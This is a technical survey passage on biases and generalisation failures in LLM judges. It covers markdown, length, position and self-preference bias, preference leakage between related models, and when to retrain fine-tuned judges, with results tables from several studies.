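| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
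| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

With only 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as high as 0.14, so the true bias behind the two negative scores could easily be zero. Most of the judges show a much stronger preference for markdown. People might like markdown too, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The gap is wide, though the human figure comes from only two people.

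Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter response was made by cutting the longer one to about 40% of its length. The longer response is better in these pairs, and each of the five judges picked it at least 88% of the time. Simply penalising length would make judges get these pairs wrong.

Of the remedies Soumik compared, step-by-step reasoning reduced the markdown preference most, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. No remedy reduced the length preference in every model. The method that agreed best with people combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging the answers in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with the MT-Bench votes from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's markdown preference also rose slightly, to 0.73, so higher agreement with people doesn't mean that a particular bias has gone away.

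If layout isn't part of the rubric, the simplest fix is to strip the formatting from both responses before judging. This should also work for tuned judges, but their builders still have to measure their biases separately because Soumik's scores cover only prompted models.

A harder test makes the wrong answer look better than the correct one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds equations, step headings and invented citations to the wrong answer and leaves the correct answer in plain text. A judge that picks the wrong answer here is letting presentation outweigh correctness, which is worse than favouring markdown when the content is equal.

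### JudgeLM's changes to the training data

Changing the training examples can also reduce a tuned judge's bias. For JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues added copies of examples with the two responses swapped, to reduce position bias. They also added reference answers for questions on which the base model lacks the facts, but randomly dropped some so that the judge would learn to work with or without them.

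The table shows tests of a 7B judge trained on 3,500 examples. The last two columns give the share of pairs on which the judge favoured the same position in both orders.

| Training | References in use | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 75.9 | 73.5 | 19.8 | 6.7 |
| Basic, swapped copies added | No | 76.5 | 78.9 | 15.3 | 5.8 |
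| Basic, critique before scores | No | 75.5 | 74.4 | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| Basic | Yes | 73.1 | 67.8 | 29.4 | 2.8 |
| With references | Yes | 80.2 | 81.2 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| With references | No | 75.7 | 73.4 | 20.9 | 5.7 |
| References sometimes dropped | Yes | 80.4 | 81.2 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| References sometimes dropped | No | 76.9 | 77.1 | 17.3 | 5.6 |

Adding swapped copies of the training examples raised consistency by more than five points but barely changed agreement with GPT-4. Training on 10,000 examples without swapping raised consistency about as much, to 78.3%, and a 33B judge reached 85.2% with the original 3,500. Swapping is still worth doing because it needs no new labels.

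The results for writing the critique first show why the last two columns matter. Writing it first cut the judge's lean towards the first response from 13 points to under five, but did not make the judge much more reliable. Its verdict still changed with the order of the responses on about a quarter of pairs.

Reference answers helped most, provided the judge had trained with them. A judge trained without references did worse when given one, and its bias towards the first response doubled. A judge trained with references but used without them agreed with GPT-4 75.7% of the time, almost the same as the basic judge, so the results hardly support Zhu and colleagues' claim that this mismatch is also a problem. Dropping some references during training gave good results with and without them, so it is a sensible default for a judge that will only sometimes have a reference answer.

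### Training on attractive wrong answers

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, built training pairs in which the worse response looks better. For 3,062 pairs, they followed LLMBar's method. GPT-4 wrote the worse response by answering a slightly different question, and the better response, which answered the real question, came from a weaker model or an existing dataset. For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a convincing answer with a deliberate fault, such as a missing part or a false fact. In one example, a fluent description of the kookaburra, an Australian bird, gives its native country as Korea.

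The team then removed pairs that both GPT-3.5 and an early version of the judge got right, because they were too easy for the judge to learn much from. This filter and a check that the bad answers really were bad removed about 60% of what the models had generated.

Park and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 268,000 ordinary preference examples, with and without the 8,504 new pairs.

| Test | Untuned | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias |
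|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 |
| Invented detail when the prompt lacks its text | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 |
| All six bias types | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 |
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 44.8 | 63.7 | 76.3 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 72.2 | 73.7 | 77.9 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 64.9 | 79.5 | 89.0 |

The first three rows come from a set of only 80 handmade pairs, so the scores for individual biases are rough. The second row covers prompts such as a request to summarise an article the user forgot to attach. Training on ordinary preference data made the judge worse at these, probably because responses that ask for the missing text are rarely the preferred ones in such data.

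The last row is more surprising. Adding OffsetBias raised consistency by another 9.5 points, even though both tuned judges had already trained on swapped copies. Removing the swapped copies lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, but consistency fell on one, rose on another and stayed the same on the third. A judge that can identify the better response is less likely to rely on position, so harder training pairs may reduce position bias as much as swapping does.

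Some of the LLMBar gain comes from training on pairs made by LLMBar's own method. Without those pairs, accuracy on LLMBar fell by 14 points, while accuracy on the other two benchmarks barely changed. The pairs with deliberate faults are the better choice for a general judge, because removing them lowered accuracy by three to five points on all three benchmarks.

The method can also create a new bias. Most of the bad responses came from GPT-4, so a judge could learn to reject anything that reads like GPT-4. To counter this, Park and colleagues recommend mixing the pairs with ordinary preference data, in which GPT-4's responses usually win. They also added OffsetBias to a scalar reward model. The model's accuracy on length bias rose from 41.2% to 82.4%, but its accuracy on questions about idioms and other familiar knowledge fell from 91.7% to 58.3%. That drop is eight verdicts out of 24, so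 it may exaggerate the damage, but it is a good reason to test every bias after trying to fix one.

Zhou and colleagues generate bad responses with a specific bias built in. They use these responses to train judges, with reinforcement learning for judges that write text and a contrastive loss for scalar reward models. They report that this reduces the biases and largely preserves general accuracy.

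### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others that people consider equally good. Panickssery and colleagues found it in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 when each judged summaries of news articles. They could detect a bias without human ratings by adding up how often each of two models picked its own summary over the other's. If the two judges agreed about quality, the total would be 100%. If GPT-4 picked its own summary 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 picked its own 60% of the time, the total would be 130%. The total was above 100% for every pair of models.

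Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favoured their own text because they recognised it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by humans and other models 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised their self-recognition accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own text rose with it. This fits the explanation but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't prove it.

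A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. On maths questions where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

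Both figures can be true because the judge's own answer is seldom wrong. A judge that picks its own answer in all 960 pairs where that answer is right, and in 34 of the 40 where it is wrong, would score about 97% on the first measure and 85% on the second.

Even the 86% may not be favouritism. A model that got a maths problem wrong probably believes its wrong answer, and would choose the same answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured

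$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge picks that answer over the same better one. Only this difference counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons from reruns of four earlier studies, just 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

| Judge and task | Items | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
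|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 20 | 54.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 129 | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 58 | 65.4 | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 324 | 43.5 | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 59 | 49.2 | −17.8 |

The average hides some large effects, mostly in bigger models, although several of these are based on few items because strong models make few mistakes. The last row uses one of the two news datasets in which Panickssery and colleagues first found self-preference. On that dataset, GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models' inferior summaries. But the labels for chat, translation and summaries came from other language models, so those rows are less certain than the maths ones.

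The study also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' finding that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. With the control in place, reasoning had inconsistent effects and made some Qwen models favour themselves more.

Hiding who wrote each response is a simpler precaution. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the source. Labelling an item as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes several leading models that recognise quality well but still favour their own outputs.

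### Preference leakage

A fine-tuned judge often grades models that learned from the same teacher, though it rarely grades its own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on text from a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate "student" on each set of answers, starting from the same pretrained checkpoint. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

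If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the leakage score for two models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right]$$

where $\bar{W}_i$ is the average win rate that the two judges give to student $i$. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is. Its average is 50%, so its own teacher's verdicts put it 20% above average. The same is true of Gemini's student, and the score is 20%.

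With Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen2.5 14B students showed the same pattern. Leakage can therefore be large, but it doesn't always occur. The next table covers Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families, and shows how leakage varied with the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

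| Relation | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| The writer had trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series | 2.8 |

The bias also depended on the amount of related text in the training data, and it didn't clearly vanish below any level. Students that learned the teacher's preferences through DPO, instead of copying its answers, scored only 5.2%.

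The bias seems to come from the style of the student models' answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove that style, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost the same effect. The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their students, so asking a judge to identify them is not a useful check.

All the judges in these experiments were prompted general models, but the risk also applies to tuned judges. JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's judgments, and many open chatbots were trained on its responses. These judges might therefore favour such a chatbot over an unrelated model, even when the judge and the chatbot have different base models.

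### Values inherited from the base model

A judge can also inherit preferences unrelated to who wrote the response. Christian and colleagues tracked how Llama's leaning towards independence and Gemma's towards relationships changed during reward model training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between a Llama and a Gemma reward model narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking.

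Roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap between those two, but were not enough for Qwen, which leaned towards relationships even more than Gemma. In another team's reward models, a clear gap between Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

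Christian and colleagues didn't test judges that write critiques. But the difference starts in the base models, and most tuned judges train on far fewer than 100,000 human preferences, so a judge built on these models could well inherit it. A builder whose judge will grade personal advice can write a few dozen pairs of equally good answers, with one answer in each pair stressing independence and the other relationships, and check whether two candidate base models favor different answers.

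### Testing for kinship

The first step is to list the judge's relatives, which are other models from its base family, the teacher that wrote its critiques or labels, and any model known to have been trained on that teacher's outputs. If possible, the builder should leave the relatives' responses out of the training pairs, so that the judge doesn't learn to associate their style with winning. If that would remove too much data, those responses should at least win and lose about equally often. Making them always lose would risk the reverse bias that Park and colleagues warn about.

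The second step is to compare the judge's errors with human labels on pairs of one related and one unrelated response. Li and colleagues use the measure

$$\text{error bias} = \frac{\text{judge wrongly picks the relative}}{\text{people prefer the other}} - \frac{\text{judge wrongly picks the other}}{\text{people prefer the relative}}$$

where each term is a number of pairs. Suppose people prefer the unrelated response in 100 pairs and the related one in another 100. If the judge wrongly picks the relative in 24 of the first group and wrongly rejects it in 10 of the second, the error bias is 14 points. The 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so 200 pairs are just enough to detect an effect of this size.

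A positive result doesn't prove that kinship is the cause, because the related model might write longer answers, which many judges like. Running a second judge from an unrelated family on the same pairs helps to rule this out. If it also shows an error bias of about 14 points, the cause is probably length or style. For questions with checkable answers, the control used by Roytburg and colleagues works too, but the replacement answer should come from an unrelated model, because otherwise any favouritism towards the whole family would cancel out.

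Li and colleagues measured an error bias of 17.8 points when GPT-4 judged chatbots trained on its outputs. Warning the judge or paraphrasing the responses didn't help, and step-by-step reasoning lowered the bias only to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores with held-out examples lowered it to 7.3, so labelled pairs are useful for correcting the bias as well as finding it.

Using a judge from another company may not avoid the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure related to Cohen's kappa to find how much more often models make the same mistakes than their accuracy would produce by chance. Judges without an answer key gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama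 3.1 70B's, although Llama was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Some of this comes from judges missing mistakes they would make themselves rather than from favouritism, but it distorts a ranking just as much.

Before choosing a second judge, a builder can check whether two models make the same mistakes by giving both a few hundred questions with known answers and counting how often they choose the same wrong answer. For a scalar reward model meant to train another model, however, sharing a lineage with that model helped in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

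## How judges cope with new models, questions and tasks

After a judge is trained, new models write different answers, users ask new questions, and teams use the judge for tasks it never trained on. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argued in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuned judges handle such changes poorly because training on one task turns a language model into a classifier for that task.

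### Four judges on each other's tests

Huang and colleagues ran four open judges from 2023 on each other's test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare pairs of responses, Prometheus to score single responses, and Auto-J to do both. The table shows percentage agreement with the labels for the three pairwise tests and correlation with the intended scores for Prometheus's test.

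| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B, choosing | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each response alone | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

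Judges do worst when the format changes. Prometheus almost always fails when it has to choose between two responses, but it regains much of the lost performance when it scores each response separately and a program compares the scores. Judges already trained on the pairwise format did better on response pairs from other teams. JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J beat PandaLM there.

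New instructions also had little effect on the judges. When prompted to explain before deciding, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their old format. With prompts about one specific quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, Auto-J and Prometheus mostly scored about the same as with their original prompts. The exception is a safety test on which the new prompt raised Auto-J's score from 71.8% to 86.9%. That gain may be an error, because another table in the paper gives 72.8% for what looks like the same set-up.

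Huang and colleagues also criticize the tuned judges because worked examples in the prompt didn't help them. Adding two to four examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. But examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so this problem isn't specific to fine-tuned judges.

### A classifier a twentieth of the size

To test the classifier idea directly, Huang and colleagues trained three new models on each judge's training data. The first was Vicuna 7B, which generated its verdict as text. The second was the same base model with an added output layer that returned only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that can label text but can't generate it.

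| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, writing | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 7B, output layer | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.85 |
| DeBERTa, output layer | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.84 |

The small classifier, DeBERTa, does about as well as the 7B judge on three of the four tests. It falls well behind on Auto-J's test, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it accepts at most 512 tokens and many of the items are longer. On PandaLM's test, its accuracy matches the 7B judge's but its F1 score is nine points lower, so it probably does worse on the rarer verdicts.

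This result is strong evidence about the test sets. If a model that can't generate text gets 81% on JudgeLM's test, a score of 82% there is very weak evidence that a judge can evaluate answers in general. The result is weaker evidence about what happens inside the 7B judge. The verdicts of Vicuna and DeBERTa resembled each other much more than they resembled GPT-4's, but that would also be true of two models that had learned the same labels well in different ways.

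This may be good news for a team whose task is fixed, since a small classifier is far cheaper to run. For other teams, Huang and colleagues recommend caution and suggest sending the judge's least confident verdicts to a stronger model.

### Judges that train on many tasks

The four judges are old models built on LLaMA, Vicuna and Llama 2, and most were trained on only one prompt template. Auto-J, the only one trained on both formats, transferred best. It was also almost twice the size of JudgeLM and PandaLM and learned from human preferences, so the mix of formats may not fully explain its better transfer.

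Xu and colleagues, who trained the FARE judges on several tasks at once, cite two earlier projects in which multi-task judges handled tasks, prompts and criteria they hadn't seen. They also say that recent judges trained with RL typically learn a single task from a small dataset. If so, the 2024 criticism could also apply to some of the newest judges.

More recent results are mixed. The 14B and 32B versions of Scientific Judge lost almost nothing on other fields after training only on computer science papers. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) fine-tuned decision models and found that a 4B model improved only on the kinds of task in its training data. A 0.6B model improved more broadly, for example from 22.2% to 60.5% at sorting bank customers' requests, largely because it learned to answer in the right format. According to the paper, fine-tuning can't supply knowledge that the base model lacks.

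Training a judge on several formats and reworded criteria is therefore a sensible way to avoid the worst failures in Huang's table. Such training is much less certain to help with an unfamiliar subject.

### Answers from stronger models

A judge can also fail on the task it was trained for if newer models write the answers. Singh and colleagues ran the most careful experiment on this, using two sets of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR, with 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, with multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

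The nine models that supplied the answers fell into two groups by their accuracy on the maths problems. The weak group (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and Ministral 8B) got 17–26% right. The strong group (Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B) got 42–50% right. The strong models are mostly newer, though Ministral 8B came out a month after the two Qwen2.5 models, so the experiment tests judges on stronger answers, and only roughly on newer ones.

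The team trained judges from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, using SFT, DPO or a loss that combines the two. GPT-4o wrote the example judgments. The team kept only pairs for which GPT-4o had written at least one right and one wrong judgment, so that every method learned from the same pairs. Each maths judge had about 70,000 training examples, all from the weak group or all from the strong group, with the same questions in both cases. No judge trained on answers from its own base model.

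Two measures summarise the results:

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$\text{Acc}$ is consistent accuracy, and its subscript gives the group whose answers the judge is grading. The subscript on $J$ gives the group whose answers the judge trained on. FutureProof is the change in consistent accuracy when a judge trained on weak answers grades strong answers instead of weak ones. RefreshAdvantage is the gain in consistent accuracy on strong answers from training on strong answers instead of weak ones. The table covers maths questions that weren't in the training data.

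| Base model and method | Weak-trained, weak answers | Weak-trained, strong answers | Strong-trained, strong answers | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | −4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | −5.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | −1.6 | 4.3 |
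| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | −3.5 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | −3.2 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | −6.2 | 5.9 |

Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 3.6 points on average. The untuned base models also did worse on the strong models' answers, by 3.0 points for Llama, 4.7 for Ministral and 2.7 for Mistral, an average of 3.5. Most of the FutureProof drop therefore seems to come from the strong group's pairs being harder to judge, perhaps because a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing. Singh and colleagues instead conclude that the tuned judges don't generalize to stronger models.

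RefreshAdvantage is much better evidence because it compares two judges on the same pairs. Newer training data helped in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average. The gain was small with SFT and 4.0 to 7.6 points with the other two methods. With 2,500 pairs in each test, a gap of one or two points could be chance, but a gap of four or more is unlikely to be.

The paper also reports that larger judges gain more from fresh data, and attributes the 7.6-point gain to the larger model. But its accuracy table lists that gain for Ministral 8B, and the 8B and 24B Mistral judges gained almost the same amount with DPO. So the maths results show no clear effect of size.

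The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the team trained only the two Mistral models. FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4. MMLU-Pro questions depend more on knowledge than on long reasoning, so a judge of factual answers may stay usable for longer than a judge of maths. The study used only questions with checkable answers, so how quickly a judge of essays or advice goes out of date is unknown.

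### Older answers and continued training

Teams that retrain a judge usually still want to grade older models, if only to keep a leaderboard comparable. On maths, the judges trained on strong answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on weak answers than the judges trained on those weak answers. The average loss was 1.1 points, which is small compared with the 4.1-point gain on strong answers. On MMLU-Pro, the judges lost hardly anything, and several improved.

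The DPO-trained judges did not always improve on older answers, although Singh and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. On maths, Mistral 24B lost 2.3 points with DPO and 2.9 with the combined loss. A new judge can replace an old one, but someone should check it on the old answers first.

These judges also show that training data affects which answers a judge assesses accurately. Untuned models judged weak answers more accurately than strong ones, but after training on strong answers, eight of the nine maths judges did better on the strong ones.

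Retraining from the base model takes the most compute, so the team also tried training the old judges further. It gave the DPO judges trained on weak answers one more epoch on strong answers, which took about 1,000 steps instead of the 2,800 for a new judge.

| Accuracy on strong answers | Llama 8B | Ministral 8B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 33.9 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Old judge, continued on strong answers | 37.2 | 54.8 | 66.1 |
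| New judge, trained on strong answers | 40.9 | 59.2 | 69.7 |

The table shows that, for the two Mistral models, a judge retrained from scratch was still 3.7 to 4.3 points better than a continued one. This contradicts Singh and colleagues' claim that the benefit of retraining from scratch "largely disappears" for these models, which they read as a success for continued training. The near-zero figures in their plot are the gain of the continued judge over the old one.

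The extra epoch raised the Mistral judges' accuracy on new strong answers by about three points when the questions came from the training set. On unseen questions, it added nothing for Ministral and less than a point for Mistral 24B, so it may mainly have helped them memorize the questions. A longer run, or one that mixed old and new answers, might work better. On this evidence, retraining from the base model is the safer choice when the team has the resources.

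### New questions

The largest losses in the study came from new questions. The judges did worse on these than on new answers to training questions in 29 of 30 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points on maths and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro.

The untuned models serve as a control. They scored almost the same on both sets of questions, with a gap of at most 1.7 points on maths, so the unseen questions weren't much harder. The tuned judges had learned something about particular questions, most likely the right answers.

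The best judge, Mistral 24B trained on strong answers with the combined loss, also had the largest drop in score, from 81.3% on familiar questions to 71.1% on new ones. SFT judges usually had smaller drops, but they started from lower scores. The SFT version of the same judge scored only 47.7% on new questions, so a small drop is a poor reason to choose a training method.

If the judge will grade new models on a fixed set of questions for years, training it on those questions is a legitimate way to gain up to ten points of accuracy, as long as the team doesn't claim the same accuracy on other questions. If users will supply the questions, only the judge's accuracy on unseen questions matters.

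Sometimes the right answer to a question changes, such as who holds a record. An updated reference answer should solve this if the judge follows it over any answer it has memorised. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested 13 untuned judges by having them grade the same responses twice, once with the original reference and once with a different one. A judge that follows the reference should do equally well both times. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.6% to 64.2% when the new reference was a random answer. It fell only from 96.3% to 92.8% when the new reference was plausible, which is closer to what happens when facts change. On a set of science questions, however, it fell 13 points even with plausible references. A fine-tuned judge that has memorised answers could do worse, so it is worth testing one with a few dozen updated references.

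### A shortcut in the training data

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives the clearest example of a judge that learned the wrong thing. The judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. In one part of the benchmark Who&When Pro, the agent plays a text game set in a house. In one run it has to put a cellphone in a desk, decides that a CD is much the same kind of object, and picks up the CD instead.

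The benchmark's failures were created by inserting an instruction into the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. As a side effect, the log contains the agent's reasoning only up to the faulty step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore gives the right answer in 310 of 311 runs, without reading the reasoning itself.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen3 8B on the labels, twice each. As is usual, they kept all runs of the same task on one side of the split. They then had DeepSeek V4 Pro fill the empty reasoning fields after the error with sensible sentences about the task. The faulty step did not change, so a judge that was detecting the mistake should have given the same answer.

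| Judge | Accuracy on the original logs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tuned | 99.7–100 | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned | 99.7–100 | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | – | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | 9.0 |

On the original logs, a 1.5B model beats GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but after the change it is almost always wrong. The added text made the task slightly harder for all the judges, which explains at most nine points of the drop. When Xu and Gao instead added a stock sentence to the steps before the error, the tuned judges they tested did no worse. This left the end of the reasoning in place.

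The tuned 8B judges still scored about 64–69% after the change, higher than GPT-4.1, so they must have learned something else as well, which could be real skill at finding mistakes or another shortcut. A simple classifier that looks only at the words in each step's reasoning, without comparing steps, finds the faulty step in all 311 original runs and in 91% of them after the change.

The ordinary held-out test revealed none of this because its logs came from the same process as the training logs. The same could happen with any training set in which a program or model makes the bad responses in a consistent way, including many of those used to train today's judges. Xu and Gao's evidence for tuned judges comes from only one agent and two model sizes, and the judges output only a step number. Nobody knows whether writing a critique first would have protected them.

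Another benchmark in the audit shows why planted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the words of the current step each got 82 of 163 failures right, but they tied only because of the benchmark's mix of planted and natural errors. The classifier got 65.7% of the planted errors right, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On agents' own failures, GPT-4.1 got 54.5% right and the classifier 20.0%.

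### A maintenance routine

Whenever a new generation of models arrives, the builder should collect a few hundred of their answers and get gold labels for them. The builder should then run both the fine-tuned judge and the untuned base model (with its best prompt) on these answers and on the old test items.

| | Old models' answers | New models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned judge | 80 | 74 |
| Untuned base model | 68 | 63 |

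The judge has dropped six points, which looks like a reason to retrain. But the base model has dropped five, so the new answers are mostly just harder. If the base model had stayed at 68, the judge's lead would have halved from 12 points to six, and its training data would probably be out of date. The useful figure is

$$(J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}}) - (B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}})$$

where $J$ is the judge's accuracy and $B$ the base model's. It is −1 in the first case and −6 in the second. With 500 items in each set, and the two models differing in correctness on a fifth of them, its standard error is about 2.8 points. A value of −6 is just large enough to act on, and −3 isn't.

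This comparison also shows when to stop using the judge. A newer open model with a good prompt may outperform it, and the money already spent on training is then not enough reason to keep it.

Checks for shortcuts should begin before training, because the simplest one needs only the data. The builder trains a simple word classifier on part of the input, such as the responses without the question, or on the response lengths alone. If it predicts the labels much better than chance, the data contains a cue, though the judge may not use it. To find out, the builder trains the judge, changes the cue in some held-out items without changing the right verdict, and compares the judge's loss with the base model's. Xu and Gao needed about 20 GPU-hours for all their experiments, so compute is not a good reason to skip these checks.

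Accuracy matters more here than which steps the wrong answers name. After the change, the reasoning continued to the last step of the log, but at most 8.4% of any tuned judge's answers moved to that step. Most of the new mistakes named steps between the error and the last step. A builder who checked only whether answers had moved to the last step would have passed these judges.

When the judge needs retraining, the new training set should include answers from current models and questions that weren't in earlier training sets. Keeping some older answers seems sensible if the judge still has to grade older models, though Singh and colleagues didn't test a mix of old and new answers. The builder should keep some questions out of all current and future training sets to measure accuracy on unseen questions.

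Replacing the judge changes the scores even when the systems it grades stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced one prompted judge, Mistral Small 3.1, with version 3.2 without changing the prompt or anything else. After the swap, 59% of the research proposals in the top 30% were different. The new version gave a single score to 93% of all proposals, so rescaling can't recover a ranking among them. Before switching, the team should run the old and new judges on the same saved outputs and compare both with the human labels. It should then regrade every system it still wants to compare, because scores from the old and new judges aren't directly comparable.
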